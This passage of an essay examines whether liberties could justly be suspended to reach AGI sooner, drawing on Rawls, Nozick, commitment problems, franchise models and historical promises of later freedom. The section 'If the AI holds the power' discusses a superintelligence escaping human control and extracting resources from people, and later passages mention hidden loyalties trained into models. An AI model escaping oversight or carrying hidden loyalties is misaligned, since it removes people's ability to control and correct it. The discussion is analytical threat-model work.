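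These are good reasons to value liberty highly, but they may not justify a lexical ranking. In *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, the political theorist Robert Taylor argues that Rawls sometimes moves too quickly from liberty's high value to its lexical priority. Even if liberty helps to secure something essential, such as self-respect, some gain of another kind might still outweigh a loss of liberty. Taylor thinks one of Rawls's arguments can be repaired with Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy, which ranks the ability to choose and revise one's aims above achieving any of them. A reader who doesn't share that view of autonomy will probably remain unconvinced.

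Rawls more or less accepts this limit. He writes that if someone believes every human interest can be traded for every other at some rate, the discussion has reached an "impasse". He can then only try to show that his scheme as a whole fits what citizens of a democracy already believe. So he explains why somebody might refuse to do calculations like Bostrom's, in which a long enough life makes up for almost any loss of freedom, but he doesn't refute them.

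His case is weakest for political liberties such as the vote. He allows that they may serve largely to protect the other liberties, but still ranks them with the rest because people need that protection. If everyone could be certain that the government would restore their freedom on time, they would have less need of a vote to protect themselves, though they would still lose their equal standing and their say over everything else the government did in the meantime. The case for postponing elections therefore depends on trust more than the case for almost any other restriction does.

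### Nozick and the number of people left unfree

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side constraints, meaning that a government must not violate them even to prevent a larger number of violations by somebody else. His reason is that people are separate. If a government makes one person suffer so that others may benefit, it uses that person, because no larger being exists who bears the loss and also enjoys the gain.

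Nozick's constraints cover more than Rawls's list, because they include property. They would forbid a state to seize farmland for a data centre or to tax the owners of AGI to support everyone else, since Nozick thought taxes on earnings were on a par with forced labour. A society that followed him might build AGI without coercing anybody but leave most people with no claim to what the AGI produced.

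The two philosophers also disagree about people willing to make the exchange. Nozick thought a free system would let a person sell herself into slavery. Rawls held that the basic liberties are inalienable, so an agreement to give one up has no legal force, even if it was voluntary. If thousands of engineers signed away their freedom of speech for ten years to work on AGI in a closed town, Nozick would expect them to keep their word. Rawls would let them stay silent if they wished, but no court could punish them for speaking.

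Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think that side constraints can defeat their own purpose. Suppose that jailing 1,000 innocent critics for five years would bring AGI sooner, and that AGI would free 100,000 political prisoners who would otherwise serve another ten years. The plan would cause 5,000 years of wrongful imprisonment and prevent a million. Samuel Scheffler asked in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) how it can be wrong to do something bad if doing it would reduce the total number of bad acts of exactly that kind.

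Nozick can answer that in one case the government would do the jailing itself, while in the other it would fail to stop someone else. Most people find some merit in this answer, though it becomes harder to defend as the numbers grow. Nozick left open whether a government might violate rights to avert a "catastrophic moral horror". Many people who believe in constraints think they can be overridden at some point, so for them the size and likelihood of the benefit still matter.

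Doubt about whether the plan would work is a weaker objection than one might expect. The critics would certainly go to prison, while the prisoners would be free only if the plan worked. But a million years is 200 times 5,000, so on the numbers alone the plan is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in 200. A better objection is that jailing critics might well delay AGI, since developers learn about their mistakes partly from critics.

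The consequentialist argument is also much stronger in this example, which weighs imprisonment against imprisonment, than in the usual case for "AI first", which weighs lost liberties against wealth. A society that gives up wealth rather than jail its critics is not allowing more jailing somewhere else. To justify trading liberty for wealth, a consequentialist has to either show that being poor is bad in the same way as being in prison or argue from welfare instead of freedom.

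### Those who pay and those who gain

Over a short period, the people whose liberty is restricted might be the same people who benefit later. Over a long period, they would be different people. In a 1784 essay, Kant found it disconcerting that each generation seems to toil for its successors, like builders working on a house that only the final generation will live in. He thought this was unavoidable for a species whose members die but whose knowledge accumulates. He was describing how history seemed to work, and did not suggest that governments should bring this about.

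The Russian writer Alexander Herzen was angrier. He called human development a kind of chronological unfairness, because people who live later profit from earlier labour without making the same sacrifices. In *From the Other Shore* (1850), he asked whether the living should be caryatids, the stone women who hold up the roofs of Greek temples, supporting a floor for others to dance on some day. He also wrote that an infinitely distant goal is a trap, and that a goal ought to be closer and workers should at least get their wages.

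Isaiah Berlin, who admired Herzen, took up the warning in his lecture *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988). He argued that if people believe a perfect society is possible, no sacrifice will seem too great. In his image, they will keep breaking eggs for an omelette that never appears, and they will get used to breaking them. The arithmetic of "AI first" can justify sacrifices in the same way. A one in 200 chance of a thousand years of freedom would be worth giving up five years of it. If the gain were 100,000 years, a one in 20,000 chance would be enough.

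Berlin accepted some trade-offs, because he thought that real values, such as liberty and equality, conflict, and that people have to give up some of one to get some of another. He even accepted that coercion might be justified for a near-term goal when people were desperate. But he thought a final state without such conflicts was impossible, because the values are incompatible. AGI might cure cancer, but on Berlin's view it could not give everybody both complete liberty and complete equality.

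Rawls thinks that Kant's and Herzen's feelings are natural but misplaced. Nobody can send benefits back to the dead, so it isn't unjust that benefits flow only forwards, but a society can be unjust in how much it demands of each generation. To decide how much is fair, he supposes that people behind the veil of ignorance don't know which generation they belong to. They choose how much to save at each stage of development, wanting all earlier generations to have followed the same rule. They would ask little of poor generations and more of richer ones, because they might turn out to live in a poor one.

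Rawls calls the result the *just savings principle*. Once a society has secure and just institutions in which everyone can exercise the basic liberties, justice no longer requires it to save. Reaching that point doesn't take great wealth, and he thinks wealth beyond some level is more likely to be a hindrance. The United States therefore has no duty to save for AGI, though it may choose to.

The principle is about consumption, too. It can require people to spend less so that their grandchildren have schools and courts. But it ranks below the basic liberties, so outside the exception for poor societies it can't require anyone to give up free speech. Rawls contrasts it with utilitarianism, which might demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations to benefit far richer later ones. The data labellers in Nairobi are in a similar position to those poor generations, except that many of the richer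 people who benefit are alive today.

Someone could fairly object that zero is too low. If a modest effort now would let people in the next century live without disease, it would be ungenerous to refuse only because their institutions will already be fair. Rawls could agree, since he says only what justice requires, and a generation may give more than that. But giving more must be voluntary, so it does not justify coercion.

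### If AGI comes within a lifetime

Kant and Herzen were thinking of progress over centuries. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is even roughly right, most of the people who gave up freedom for AGI would live to see it and could soon benefit from it themselves. Herzen's complaint that people are made to sacrifice for the benefit of later generations would then lose much of its force.

Some people whose liberty is restricted now would die before they saw any benefit. At Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year, that would be about 310 million people over five years of restrictions. An American aged 80 has about a seven in ten chance of living another five years. The old and the ill are the most likely to die before benefiting, though they have the most to gain from faster AI development in Bostrom's model. Getting advanced AI sooner also does nothing for a resident who loses her say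 over the farmland next door if most of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere.

For Rawls, it makes no difference whether the benefit of restricting liberty comes now or later. He says explicitly that the priority of liberty holds even when the people who lose a liberty are the same ones who gain from the loss. For Nozick, a government that restricts a person for her own later benefit is not using her for the sake of others, but it is still overriding her choice. A medical student may choose to give up most of her twenties for a better life afterwards, but it would be different if the state forced her to.

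A government might answer that people will be grateful once they see what AGI can do. Rawls's discussion of paternalism offers a good reply. He imagines two thoughtful people with different religions, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's faith. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterwards, but it would still be wrong to convert them against their will, so later acceptance isn't enough to justify coercion. This matters even more if a superintelligence could persuade almost anyone to be grateful. Rawls lets others decide for a person only when her own reason has plainly failed, as with a small child or someone badly injured, and they must then follow her aims as far as these are known. Healthy adults who would rather keep their freedom and wait for AGI don't meet that description.

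The wait may also last longer than forecast. If a government suspends certain liberties "until AGI" and expects it in two years, but it takes ten, people live under the restrictions five times as long as they were told they would, and far more of them die before the restrictions end. Developers also disagree about what would count as AGI, so people could dispute whether it had arrived. A government that wanted to treat those under the restrictions fairly would lift them on a fixed date, whether or not AGI had arrived.

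## Would the promise of later freedom be kept?

People who give up freedom now in return for more freedom after AGI are relying on the government to keep its promise. The less they would have left if the government broke that promise, the more likely it must be to keep it for the trade to be worthwhile.

Suppose a year with today's freedom is worth 1. Restrictions cut this to 0.7 for ten years. If the government then keeps its promise, each of the next thirty years is worth 1.5. These made-up numbers give four possible totals.

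| Outcome | First 10 years | Next 30 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Promise kept | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Promise broken, restrictions stay | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Promise broken, restrictions lapse anyway | 7 | 30 | 37 |

Let *p* be the chance that the government keeps its promise. If a broken promise leaves people at 0.7, the exchange is worth 52*p* + 28(1 − *p*), which is more than 40 only when *p* is above 50%. If the restrictions lapse anyway and people go back to 1, the exchange is worth 52*p* + 37(1 − *p*), which is more than 40 when *p* is above 20%.

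So people's ability to reverse the restrictions matters as much as the government's sincerity. If a government has a 40% chance of keeping its word, people should refuse the exchange when a broken promise would make the restrictions permanent, but accept it when they would still have at least a 44% chance of ending the restrictions themselves.

Extending the later period from 30 years to 300 lowers the break-even chance from 20% to 2% if the restrictions would lapse even without the promised reward, but only from 50% to about 39% if they would stay. In the second case, the chance never falls below 37.5%, however long the period, because a longer future also means a longer loss. A tiny chance of a vast reward can therefore justify the restrictions only if they would end when the reward fails to appear.

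### Why a well-meaning government might break its word

A *commitment problem* arises when someone sincerely makes a promise that they will later have no reason to keep. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can have this problem even if it wants what its people want and knows exactly what its policies will do.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it won't protect houses there, but everyone can see that once houses exist, the best policy will be to protect them. So people build, and the government then pays for dams and levees. Another example is patents. Inventors work partly because they expect a patent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. A government that always chose the best policy from that day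 on would refuse the patent, and inventors who foresaw this would have less reason to invent.

A promise of freedom after AGI resembles the promise of a patent. The government makes the promise because it needs people's cooperation now, and by the time AGI arrives they have already cooperated. The government may also have honest reasons for delay. If AGI makes it easier to design a dangerous virus, another year of surveillance could look like the safest choice, and it could look that way again a year later. In Kydland and Prescott's account, this kind of failure can happen even when policymakers consider the whole future, because nothing makes later policymakers take account of how people's expectations of them shaped earlier decisions.

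They propose binding the government with rules. Rules have a drawback too, since citizens might want the surveillance to continue if the virus were a real danger. But someone other than the government holding the extra powers would have to judge whether the danger was real.

### Votes as a guarantee

Rulers have had the same problem with promises about money. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich men who ruled nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who would then tax them, because they feared revolution and had no other believable way to promise to share their wealth.

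In their model, a rich elite sets the taxes and a poor majority can revolt. A revolt always succeeds but damages the economy. In some years the damage would be small enough to make revolt worthwhile, and in others it would be total, so nobody would try. The elite will pay the poor in a year when revolt is a threat, but everyone knows the payments will stop once the threat passes.

Suppose a poor person has an income of 50 a year without transfers and 75 with the highest transfers the economy can support, and could expect 70 a year after a revolution. If the poor are able to revolt in half of all years and the elite pay transfers only in those years, she averages 62.5 over the long run, so she does better to revolt when she can. The transfers would satisfy her only if revolt were possible in about 80% of years. If the poor have the vote, however, they set the taxes themselves and she gets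 75 every year. The elite would rather accept this than lose everything in a revolution.

This implies that people who constantly threaten revolt are less likely to win the vote. The threat forces rulers to keep paying them, so they can believe a promise of continued payment even without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state without giving workers real political power.

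Their British evidence fits the model fairly well. Riots came before the main extensions of the vote, and Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, though the First World War must account for some of that. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between parties also helped to extend the vote, especially to women.

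The vote is a *commitment device*, an arrangement that makes a promise hard or impossible to break. The vote only makes it hard. In the model, nobody can take the vote back, but France took it from 2.8 million men in 1850. In *Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson later discussed Latin American coups aimed at reducing redistribution. Still, rulers who wanted to cancel an election have usually needed soldiers and officials to go along with it.

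This is a problem for any proposal to postpone elections or silence critics until AGI arrives. People would give up the vote and the free press in return for a promise of later freedom, and they would need both to enforce that promise.

### When labour stops mattering

People can also put pressure on their rulers by refusing to work. Suppose the rulers have promised citizens a transfer *T*, and citizens will stop working if they don't receive it, costing the rulers *L* in income. Rulers who care only about their income will keep the promise as long as *T* is no larger than *L*.

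| | Loss from withdrawn labour | Rulers keep, if they pay 40 | Rulers keep, if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| After AGI | 5 | 60 | 95 |

A promise of 40 is credible before AGI. Afterwards, the rulers would give at most 5, even though they are the same people with the same motives. Citizens who foresee this have a reason to demand some other guarantee while they can still hurt the rulers by striking.

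AGI might also make the rulers far richer. If their income rose to 1,000 and a strike would still cost them 5% of it, they would lose 50 by refusing to pay the 40, so they would pay. Citizens could then receive as much as before, or slightly more, even though the largest share of the rulers' income they could enforce had fallen from 60% to 5%.

Freedom is harder to protect in this way. Rulers can pay 40 out of 1,000 and barely notice, but they might lose everything they have in an honest election, and the richer they are, the more they could lose. They may therefore break a promise of freedom even if they would keep a promise about money.

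Citizens who could still remove their rulers would not need to strike. If rulers who refused to pay had a probability *v* of losing everything, they could expect to keep 95(1 − *v*), and they would pay the 40 once *v* was above about 37%. The promise then depends on whether voters or protesters could still remove a government that had AGI.

### Oil states and AI states

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues give reasons to doubt that the promise would be kept. They distinguish explicit controls, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because the state needs their labour, taxes and military service. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and people write and apply the law. If AI does these jobs, people may lose this influence without a coup or a rebellious AI. They could still vote while governments had less and less reason to act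 on the result.

The paper compares such a state with an oil state. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little from its people, so it has less reason to give them a say. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). *Position* (2026), a paper proposing taxes on AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have paid for generous public services while allowing little political freedom. The rulers with an income of 1,000 might choose to do the same.

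Taxing AI and giving everyone an income would prevent starvation, but *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that it could also give the state power over its citizens, who would have little they could withhold from it.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that this is too pessimistic, because the comparison with oil states rests on a misreading of the theory behind it. Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop that theory, was describing states that live on money from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. The government also typically owns the oil. If private citizens own the AI, the state has to tax them, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike today. Redistribution would also let more people buy their own AI.

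This criticism of the analogy is fair, but the power it describes belongs to the AI's owners. If three companies own most of the AI, the government depends on them, and they may use their position to get lower taxes. Broad ownership would help, but Goldstein and Salib expect some of it to come from redistribution, which is part of what is in doubt.

They have a better answer for the case where only a few people continue to own the AI labour. Even if one company owned all of it, they write, voters would vastly outnumber the owners and could tax the company, regulate it or take it over. A leader who wanted to win elections would have to please the majority. Norway also shows that a country can have a lot of oil and a responsive government. But Norway was a democracy long before it found the oil, and it still needs its people's work.

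The argument therefore depends on elections that governments still obey. Goldstein and Salib state this condition in their discussion of lock-in, where they consider what happens "if AGI emerges in liberal democracies". *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly assumes that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. If a country reached AGI with its elections, courts and press intact, voters would have a reasonable chance of making the government keep its promises. Even then, a president with obedient AI police might ignore an election result. The argument would not apply to a country that had suspended elections to reach AGI sooner.

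Goldstein and Salib also consider whether revolt might become impossible, which would leave elites with no special reason to share anything. They reply that new technology could give ordinary citizens more dangerous weapons, giving leaders more to fear. This may be true, but it is a poor guarantee of freedom, because a government that fears home-made viruses can use that fear to justify watching everyone. They add that leaders would have to bargain with the AI agents that kept them in power, and that poor AI agents might want redistribution too. But those agents might bargain only for themselves.

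### If the AI holds the power

If a superintelligence escaped human control, people would depend on its restraint instead of a government's. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson studies a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants something they produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. Thompson asks when it would do better to leave people some of what they produce than to take it all.

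Thompson starts with people who can still punish the AI. If punishing a theft would hurt them less than putting up with it, they will punish it, so the AI will buy the zinc instead. He then assumes the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. If it is patient, it will take only part of the zinc, because people who lose everything will move to another AI's territory.

Next he takes away the rivals. The AI might still hold back, since people who lose all their zinc have no reason to produce much more. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each year after that, and *T* what it gets every year by taking only a part. Let δ be the value it puts on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. It will take only a part if

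δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, δ must be at least 60/90, or two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it would have no natural lifespan.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people. They can protect themselves by producing just what they need to survive and making more once the AI pays in advance, because it can't steal zinc they haven't produced. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

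These results assume that people's work will remain valuable to AI. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the idea that an AI better than people at everything may still leave mining to them so it can work on harder problems. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that their work will be worth the land and energy they need to live. An AI that could run its own mines on that land might prefer to clear it of people. Goldstein and Salib similarly acknowledge that wages could fall if AI needs the same scarce resources as people. Thompson suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient AI not to harm them, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that wants nothing they make.

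Even when the bargain works, it leaves people far from free. Thompson calls the AI that takes a part each year a "rational autocrat" and says the same logic would lead a patient slave-owner to feed and educate slaves. People would be alive and possibly comfortable but have no say in how the AI ruled them.

### Ways to make the promise binding

If humans stay in control, they can try to bind their rulers before strikes and protests lose their force. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other people believe whoever made it will follow through. Six devices might help make a promise of later freedom credible.

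**Ownership shares.** A government could give everyone shares in AI companies before AGI arrives. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls it highly plausible that workers will become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people could still live well on what they own after their labour became worthless, but by default only a small fraction would own much. Handing out shares early would spread ownership more widely, and nobody would have to trust a later government to start paying.

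Somebody would still have to enforce the shareholders' rights. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people would not stay in charge by default even if they began with all the capital. In a discussion quoted in *Dos Capital*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, compares relying on property rights to showing the sea a card that says you own it. The objection is strong if an AI has escaped control. Shares offer better protection against human rulers, particularly if the rulers and their friends own the same kind of shares and would make their own property less safe by cancelling everyone else's. The shares should carry votes as well as dividends, because dividends alone give people no say in what the company does.

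**Constitutional entrenchment.** A country could write the promise into its constitution. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) lists constitutional social rights, along with the vote, among the institutions that can preserve a promise after the threat of revolt has passed. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a president who changed his mind could not cancel a constitutional right alone. Enforcement is the weak point, because judges command no troops. They rely on officials and soldiers who refuse illegal orders, and AI might replace those people.

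A right to a share of AI's profits also requires a way to collect them. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* similarly argues, against Acemoglu and Robinson's model, that states often had no means of collecting redistributive taxes before they extended the vote, and that elites may have avoided creating any. *Position* proposes passing a tax on AI use now, before governments lose their reason to care. Citizens can check whether a government that promises to share the profits of AGI is building a system to tax them. If it isn't, they should not rely on the promise.

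A restriction can expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This helps even if the government turns out to be dishonest, because people go back to 1 instead of staying at 0.7, and the break-even chance in the first example falls from 50% to 20%. The obvious danger is that legislators keep renewing the restriction. A two-year law would outlast ten years only if they renewed it five times. If each renewal had an 80% chance of passing, the law would have a 33% chance of lasting that long. If renewal required a larger majority and had only a 50% chance each time, that would fall to 3%. The real chances are probably higher, since legislators who have renewed a law once may find it easier to do so again.

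A fixed expiry date avoids any argument over whether AGI has arrived, but ending a law doesn't undo everything done under it. If a surveillance network stays in place after the law expires, the next government can switch it back on, so the law should also require the government to dismantle the network.

**Staged release.** Developers could release more capable AI in steps, with the government restoring some freedom or paying some of what it owes before each one. Suppose the government owes citizens a total of 40, and the loss citizens can impose on it falls from 60 to 45, 30, 15 and finally 5 as AI improves. The government has a reason to pay only while the remaining debt is no larger than that loss. It must therefore have paid at least 10 by the time the loss is 30, 25 by the time it is 15, and 35 by the time it is 5, so nearly all the payment has to be made before AGI arrives. Thompson's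 advice to make a stronger party pay in advance follows the same logic.

A government can't distribute the wealth from AGI before AGI exists, but it can restore free speech and hold elections. It would have to do most of this early for the plan to be credible, which would leave little of the proposal to restrict freedom until AGI arrives. A staged plan also requires someone with the power to stop the next step if the government hasn't delivered what it promised for the last one. In a race with a rival country, the government will say there is no time to stop.

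**Outside verification.** Independent inspectors could check whether a government had dismantled its surveillance network and who could give orders to the most powerful AI systems. They could also look for hidden loyalties that developers had trained into a model, although the methods for finding these are unreliable. Inspectors can't force anyone to comply, but their reports can make penalties more likely. People afraid to protest alone may protest if they all learn of a broken promise on the same day.

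The inspectors need access that the government or company can't withdraw, and the freedom to publish what they find. Anthropic cooperated with METR's October assessment but still redacted key evidence. A government with something to hide would presumably allow much less.

**AI-enforced agreements.** AI could also enforce the promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that AI agents could carry out agreements with complicated conditions that ordinary contracts handle badly. For instance, the systems that ran a country's police might refuse any order to stop an election. This is the only one of the six devices that could restrain rulers who no longer needed anybody's cooperation, but only if the AI did what its designers intended and the rulers couldn't retrain it.

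The paper also warns that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use". A dictator could use AI to make threats believable, or order it to preserve his regime after his death. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AGI-enforced institutions among the developments that could fix the course of the future for a very long time.

Lock-in is a danger even when the intentions are good. Suppose a country builds an AI to enforce a rule protecting free speech, and later finds that the rule also protects automated propaganda that drowns out everybody else. If citizens can change the rule, a ruler who controls the legislature may be able to change it too, but if nobody can, the people who made it have taken away the self-determination of everyone who comes after them.

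Goldstein and Salib doubt that free societies would agree to anything so rigid when they already have contracts, laws and elections of varying strength. They also note that the best-known argument for lock-in assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which has never existed. This is reassuring about free societies that share power among many groups, but less so about a plan to win decisive power over every rival, which is an attempt to create such an institution.

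A narrower agreement would be safer. The AI could protect only the date of the next election and an honest count of the votes, and its authority could end after twenty years unless voters renewed it. People would then have to live with a mistaken rule for two decades at most, but a ruler who wanted to escape these limits could wait for the AI's authority to expire.

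## What happened to earlier promises of later freedom

Servants, soldiers and whole nations have gone without freedom because somebody promised they would have it later. Some got it on the agreed day, and others waited seventy years. These cases can't show how likely a government with AGI would be to keep its word. Historians remember them partly for their dramatic endings, so they aren't a fair sample, and counting the kept promises wouldn't give a reliable success rate. Those who made the promises ranged from tobacco planters to Lenin, and all of them still needed workers, soldiers and officials. The cases are more useful for comparing the terms of promises, because people enforced some kinds much better than others.

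### Contracts

A migrant who couldn't afford the voyage to Britain's American colonies could sign an indenture, a contract to work for a master in return for passage, food and lodging. The term was usually four to seven years. At the end the servant could claim "freedom dues", which in early Maryland meant clothes, tools, corn and a right to fifty acres of land. David Galenson (1984) estimates in *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* that between half and two-thirds of white immigrants came this way.

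Masters mostly had to keep this promise. The contract gave a date, and a servant whose master ignored it could complain to a county court. Planters also needed new servants every year, and stories of broken contracts would have put people off coming. But the courts also added months or years to a servant's term for running away or having a child, and many servants died before their terms ended. Russell Menard, in *From Servant to Freeholder* (1973), traced 275 men who arrived in Maryland as servants before the end of 1642. Only 158 appear in later records as free men, and about half of those went on to own land. The other 117 had died, left Maryland or disappeared from the records.

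The protection a contract gave also depended on how much the court valued the servant. When three servants ran away from a Virginia planter in 1640, the court gave the two Europeans four extra years of service and sentenced the third, an African called John Punch, to serve for life. Planters who cheated Europeans risked losing their supply of volunteers, but Africans were brought by force, so their treatment had no effect on how many arrived.

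Enslaved people in Cuba could buy their freedom in instalments under a custom called *coartación*. A woman priced at 500 pesos might pay 100, after which her price stayed fixed. She then owed 400 even if the market price rose to 700, and any new owner had to honour the arrangement. Alejandro de la Fuente, in *Slaves and the Creation of Legal Rights in Cuba* (2007), describes how enslaved people turned this custom into a right by repeatedly taking it to the authorities, with help from a town official whose job included representing them. The colonial government put the right in writing in 1842. It was far more useful in towns such as Havana, where a laundress could earn money and walk to the official's door, than on sugar plantations, where a cane cutter usually could do neither.

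Spain abolished slavery in Cuba in 1880 but made the freed people keep working for their former owners for up to eight more years. Local boards heard complaints, and an owner who broke the rules could lose his workers. Rebecca Scott's *Slave Emancipation in Cuba* (1985) shows how eagerly people used the new rules to get free. Cuba had about 200,000 slaves in 1877, but only about 53,000 people were still under the new system in 1885, partly because so many had bought their way out, brought complaints or left. Spain gave up the system in 1886, two years early.

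Freedom in return for military service was a riskier bargain, because the enslaved man had to serve first. During the American Revolution, William Kitchen of North Carolina bought a man called Ned Griffin to serve in his place and promised to free him afterwards. Griffin served, but Kitchen then claimed him as a slave again. Griffin petitioned the state legislature, which freed him in 1784. Kitchen can't have been the only owner to try this, because Virginia had passed a general law for men in the same position in 1783. Rhode Island avoided the problem from 1778 by freeing enslaved recruits as soon as they passed muster and compensating their owners.

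During the American Revolution, the British offered freedom to enslaved people who escaped from rebel owners. The peace terms forbade the British to take slaves with them, but Sir Guy Carleton, their commander in New York, shipped out about 3,000 of the people who had escaped. He told George Washington that breaking the promise would be dishonourable. Britain had lost the war and no longer needed their help, so his decision shows that people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. This promise was fairly easy to keep, though, because the people Carleton freed had belonged to his enemies. At Yorktown two years earlier, British officers who were short of food had driven out Black followers sick with smallpox.

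### Revolutionary rule

In *The State and Revolution*, written in 1917 shortly before he took power, Lenin argued that the workers must seize the state and use it to crush the old ruling class. Once classes had disappeared, the state would have nothing left to do and would wither away. Until then, he wrote, "So long as the state exists there is no freedom." He declined to say how long the withering away would take, because there was no evidence to go on. As safeguards, he proposed letting voters recall any official at any time, paying officials no more than workers, and replacing the standing army with the armed population.

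These safeguards were useless unless people outside the ruling party could use them. Within days of taking power, Lenin's government gave itself the right to close hostile newspapers. The decree called this a temporary measure that would end when normal life returned, but Soviet censorship lasted until 1990. In January 1918 the government dissolved the elected Constituent Assembly, in which Lenin's Bolsheviks had won about a quarter of the vote. A defender could point out that the Bolsheviks had to fight a civil war soon after taking power, and that foreign armies intervened against them, but the fighting was mostly over by 1921.

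Stalin retained the promise that the state would wither away but changed its conditions. In 1930 he told the party that the state first had to become as strong as possible. In 1939 he added that it would have to survive even under full communism if hostile capitalist countries still surrounded it. Soviet citizens could do nothing to end that encirclement, and the government decided for itself whether it had ended. A government that suspended liberties until it won an AI race could likewise change the conditions for restoring them and decide for itself whether they had been met.

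Nikita Khrushchev's 1961 party programme promised that by 1980 Soviet citizens would have free housing, free public transport and free midday meals, and that "the present generation of Soviet people shall live in communism". It set no date for the withering away of the state, which it made conditional on communism at home and on communism's victory over capitalism in the rest of the world.

In 1980 Soviet citizens could see that they were still paying for the bus. They joked about it, but they could not vote the party out, and when the party revised its programme in 1986 it dropped the timetable. A date lets people know when their rulers have broken a promise, but in this case it did nothing more. The press became free and the party lost its legal monopoly on power in 1990, after Mikhail Gorbachev had largely abandoned the plan that was supposed to lead to freedom.

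### Developmental rule

Several East Asian governments told their people that growth or national security had to come before democracy.

| Place | What the rulers said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The officers who seized power in 1961 promised civilian rule in 1963 | Their leader, Park Chung-hee, left the army, narrowly won an election in 1963 and abolished limits on his own terms in 1972. Free presidential elections came in 1987 |
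| Taiwan | The Nationalist party planned six years of "political tutelage" in China, ending in 1935, and then put Taiwan under martial law in 1949 | The party lifted martial law in 1987, and voters first elected a president directly in 1996 |
| Hong Kong | China's Basic Law of 1990 made universal suffrage the "ultimate aim", and in 2007 Beijing said voters could choose the chief executive in 2017 | In 2014 Beijing insisted on screening the candidates. In 2021 it cut directly elected seats from half of the legislature to 22% |
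| Mainland China | Deng Xiaoping said in 1987 that national elections might be possible after half a century | China has held none, and it abolished presidential term limits in 2018 |

South Korea and Taiwan are the best examples in favor of delaying freedom. Both grew rich quickly under dictatorship and are now secure democracies. But neither dictatorship had set an income level at which it would hand over power, and both gave way under pressure.

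In April 1987 South Korea's president, the former general Chun Doo-hwan, called off talks on a new constitution. In June office workers joined students in huge protests. Chun could have sent in the army, as he had in Gwangju in 1980, when soldiers killed well over a hundred people. But Seoul was about to host the Olympic Games, and the United States, which kept troops in the country, warned him against it. On 29 June his chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, accepted direct elections.

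Taiwan's Nationalists faced fewer crowds, but they had lost their seat at the United Nations in 1971 and American recognition in 1979. They badly needed support in Washington. When opponents founded an illegal party in 1986, President Chiang Ching-kuo chose not to arrest them.

The rulers of both countries also had less to fear from elections than most dictators do. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue in *From Development to Democracy* (2022) that strong ruling parties in Asia have sometimes conceded democracy because they expected to do well in it. In South Korea, Roh won in 1987 with 37% of the vote after two opposition leaders split the rest, and in Taiwan the Nationalists won in 1996 with 54%. If Slater and Wong are right, a ruler is most likely to restore elections when he thinks he can win them. A promise of later freedom is therefore more reassuring from a popular government than from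 one that has jailed its critics and has to worry about what a new government would do to it.

Wealth alone has not been enough to bring political freedom. Singapore, Lee Kuan Yew's model for putting discipline first, has a higher income per head than the United States. It holds regular elections, but the same party has won all of them since 1959, with help from restrictions on assembly and the press. Hong Kong was also rich, and its people protested in enormous numbers in 2019. They had no vote that could remove the government in Beijing, and Britain, which had signed a treaty with China over the territory, could only complain. Beijing never formally withdrew its promise of universal suffrage, but the version it offered let a committee choose who could stand. Hong Kong's legislators rejected that version in 2015, and the old system stayed in place.

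Deng's half-century has another decade left, so it is too early to say that China has broken that promise. But he said only that elections might be possible, and he left the judgement to the party.

### Emergency powers

Governments that take extra powers in a war or an epidemic usually promise to give them back. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the US government gives back some of these powers but never all of them, so it ends each crisis larger than it began. This pattern is often called a *ratchet*. Federal spending was under 2% of national output before the US entered the First World War, rose above 20% in 1919 and had fallen to about 3% by the mid-1920s.

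Higgs cared more about the government's powers than about its spending. In 1933, in peacetime, Franklin Roosevelt used a 1917 law on trade with enemy countries to close every bank in the United States. Employers started withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and they still do. Higgs also thought people get used to a larger government and stop objecting to it.

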